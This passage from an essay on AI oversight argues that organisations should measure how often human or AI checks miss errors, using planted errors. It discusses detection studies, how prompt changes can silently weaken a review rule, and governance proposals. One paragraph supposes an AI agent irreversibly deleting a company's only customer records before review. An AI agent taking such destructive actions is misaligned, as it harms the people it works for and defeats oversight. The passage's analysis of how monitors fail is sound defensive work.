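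Planted errors are often small, local faults in otherwise sound work, whereas a real error may come from misunderstanding the whole task. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave programming students AI-written code with both kinds of bug. After the first faulty program in a session, the students' next step succeeded 90% of the time if the researchers' software had planted the bug, but only 51% if the bug had arisen naturally. The students had been told about the bugs, so these figures measure how well they repaired them, not whether they would have noticed them. The software planted bugs only in programs that already worked, so Pădurean and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a fair test of difficulty, but it does show how different the two kinds of bug can be.

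Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which tests had much more trouble detecting hand-planted faults than real faults. So an overseer can't assume that adding a safety margin to the measured miss rate corrects it in the right direction. It is better to plant copies of errors the system has made, where records of them exist.

The overseer should also report the miss rate for each type of error, because an overall rate can hide large differences between types. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the false statements about cited work. Its overall detection rate was 61%. With the same T, H and k, these results would allow error rates of 4.7% for numbers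 and 1.2% for citations.

### When the credit should end

A measured miss rate applies only while people use the check as they did when somebody measured it. Four kinds of change should end the credit:

| What happens | Effect in the model | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| People use outputs before the check | Nothing stops an error from doing harm before the check | Hold the outputs back or treat them as final decisions |
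| Somebody weakens or replaces the check | The measured m no longer applies | Plant errors again before restoring any credit |
| The backlog keeps growing | m rises, or harm from waiting adds to k | Limit outputs to what the check can handle |
| An error could do irreversible harm before the check ends | k is close to H | Demand the error rate that would be acceptable with no check |

Before giving any credit, the overseer should write these conditions down and name someone to watch for them. Such a rule would have forced someone at HMRC to think again before moving the payroll check.

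A check can weaken when the set-up of the system it tests changes, even if the check itself stays the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight versions of a GPT-4o set-up to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. Under a hypothetical rule, an answer would go to a human reviewer if the model's score for it was below 0.99. All eight versions agreed with human coders 68% to 70% of the time, but the share of answers sent for review would have ranged from 0.9% to 41%.

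In the default version, the rule flagged 36% of answers. If the human coders were right, a reviewer who corrected every mistake among those answers would still have left about 35% of all errors in place. In a version that asked the model to reason step by step, that reviewer would have left about 98%. An organisation that changed its instructions hoping for better answers could have made the check miss almost every error, and its reviewers might have noticed only that they had fewer answers to check. Yorke warns that the score may have come from a point before the model's final answer, so the step-by-step result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident.

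The last row of the table matters most for AI agents, which act as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes can be damaging or irreversible, and that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch them. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, a careful review of its final report comes too late. People would have to supervise the agent while it works, or stop it from taking such actions without approval.

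### Recent proposals for matching oversight to risk

Many recent proposals would vary human oversight with risk. Few of them require evidence that the oversight works.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) combines model influence and decision consequence, the same two factors as the FDA's draft guidance, and matches each level of risk to a human role. At the highest level a person makes the final decision, at middle levels a person approves outputs before anyone acts on them, and at low levels a person monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić reasonably call it burdensome to have people approve the outputs of every AI system. They also consider how likely someone is to detect an error before it does harm, but they don't ask anyone to measure this. In their example of bank loans, a loan officer makes the final decision, and an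 officer who catches 10% of wrong recommendations would meet that requirement as well as one who catches 90%.

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) borrows the "zero trust" principle from cybersecurity, which is to trust no component until somebody has verified it. Auditors would test the underlying model, then test the finished application where people use it, and keep testing as models and settings change. This would help reveal a check that had weakened unnoticed. But the proposal does not measure how many faults the testing tools miss, so auditors would be trusting the tools more than the AI. They could apply zero trust to the tools too by planting known faults in the application and counting how many the tools miss.

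Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents and found that they generally call for testing and human oversight but leave many of the measures and thresholds to the organisations concerned. A British testing framework recommends testing whether non-technical users can identify invented, biased or off-topic outputs, which is close to measuring a miss rate. It also gives an illustrative pass mark, that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This mark is less useful without the miss rate, because if reviewers accept every correct output and miss half of the wrong ones, a system that is wrong almost 40% of the time will pass.

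Yorke proposes that organisations keep a short assurance record listing the intended use, the version tested, the rule for sending outputs to reviewers, the person responsible, the triggers for further action and anything left untested. This is the most useful of the three proposals, because it would show readers that nobody had measured how well the reviewers performed. Yorke did not test reviewers either, and says that their effectiveness needs its own assessment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise calls for a way to evaluate whether oversight works. The record could provide one if it also included the number of errors planted to test reviewers and the number they missed.
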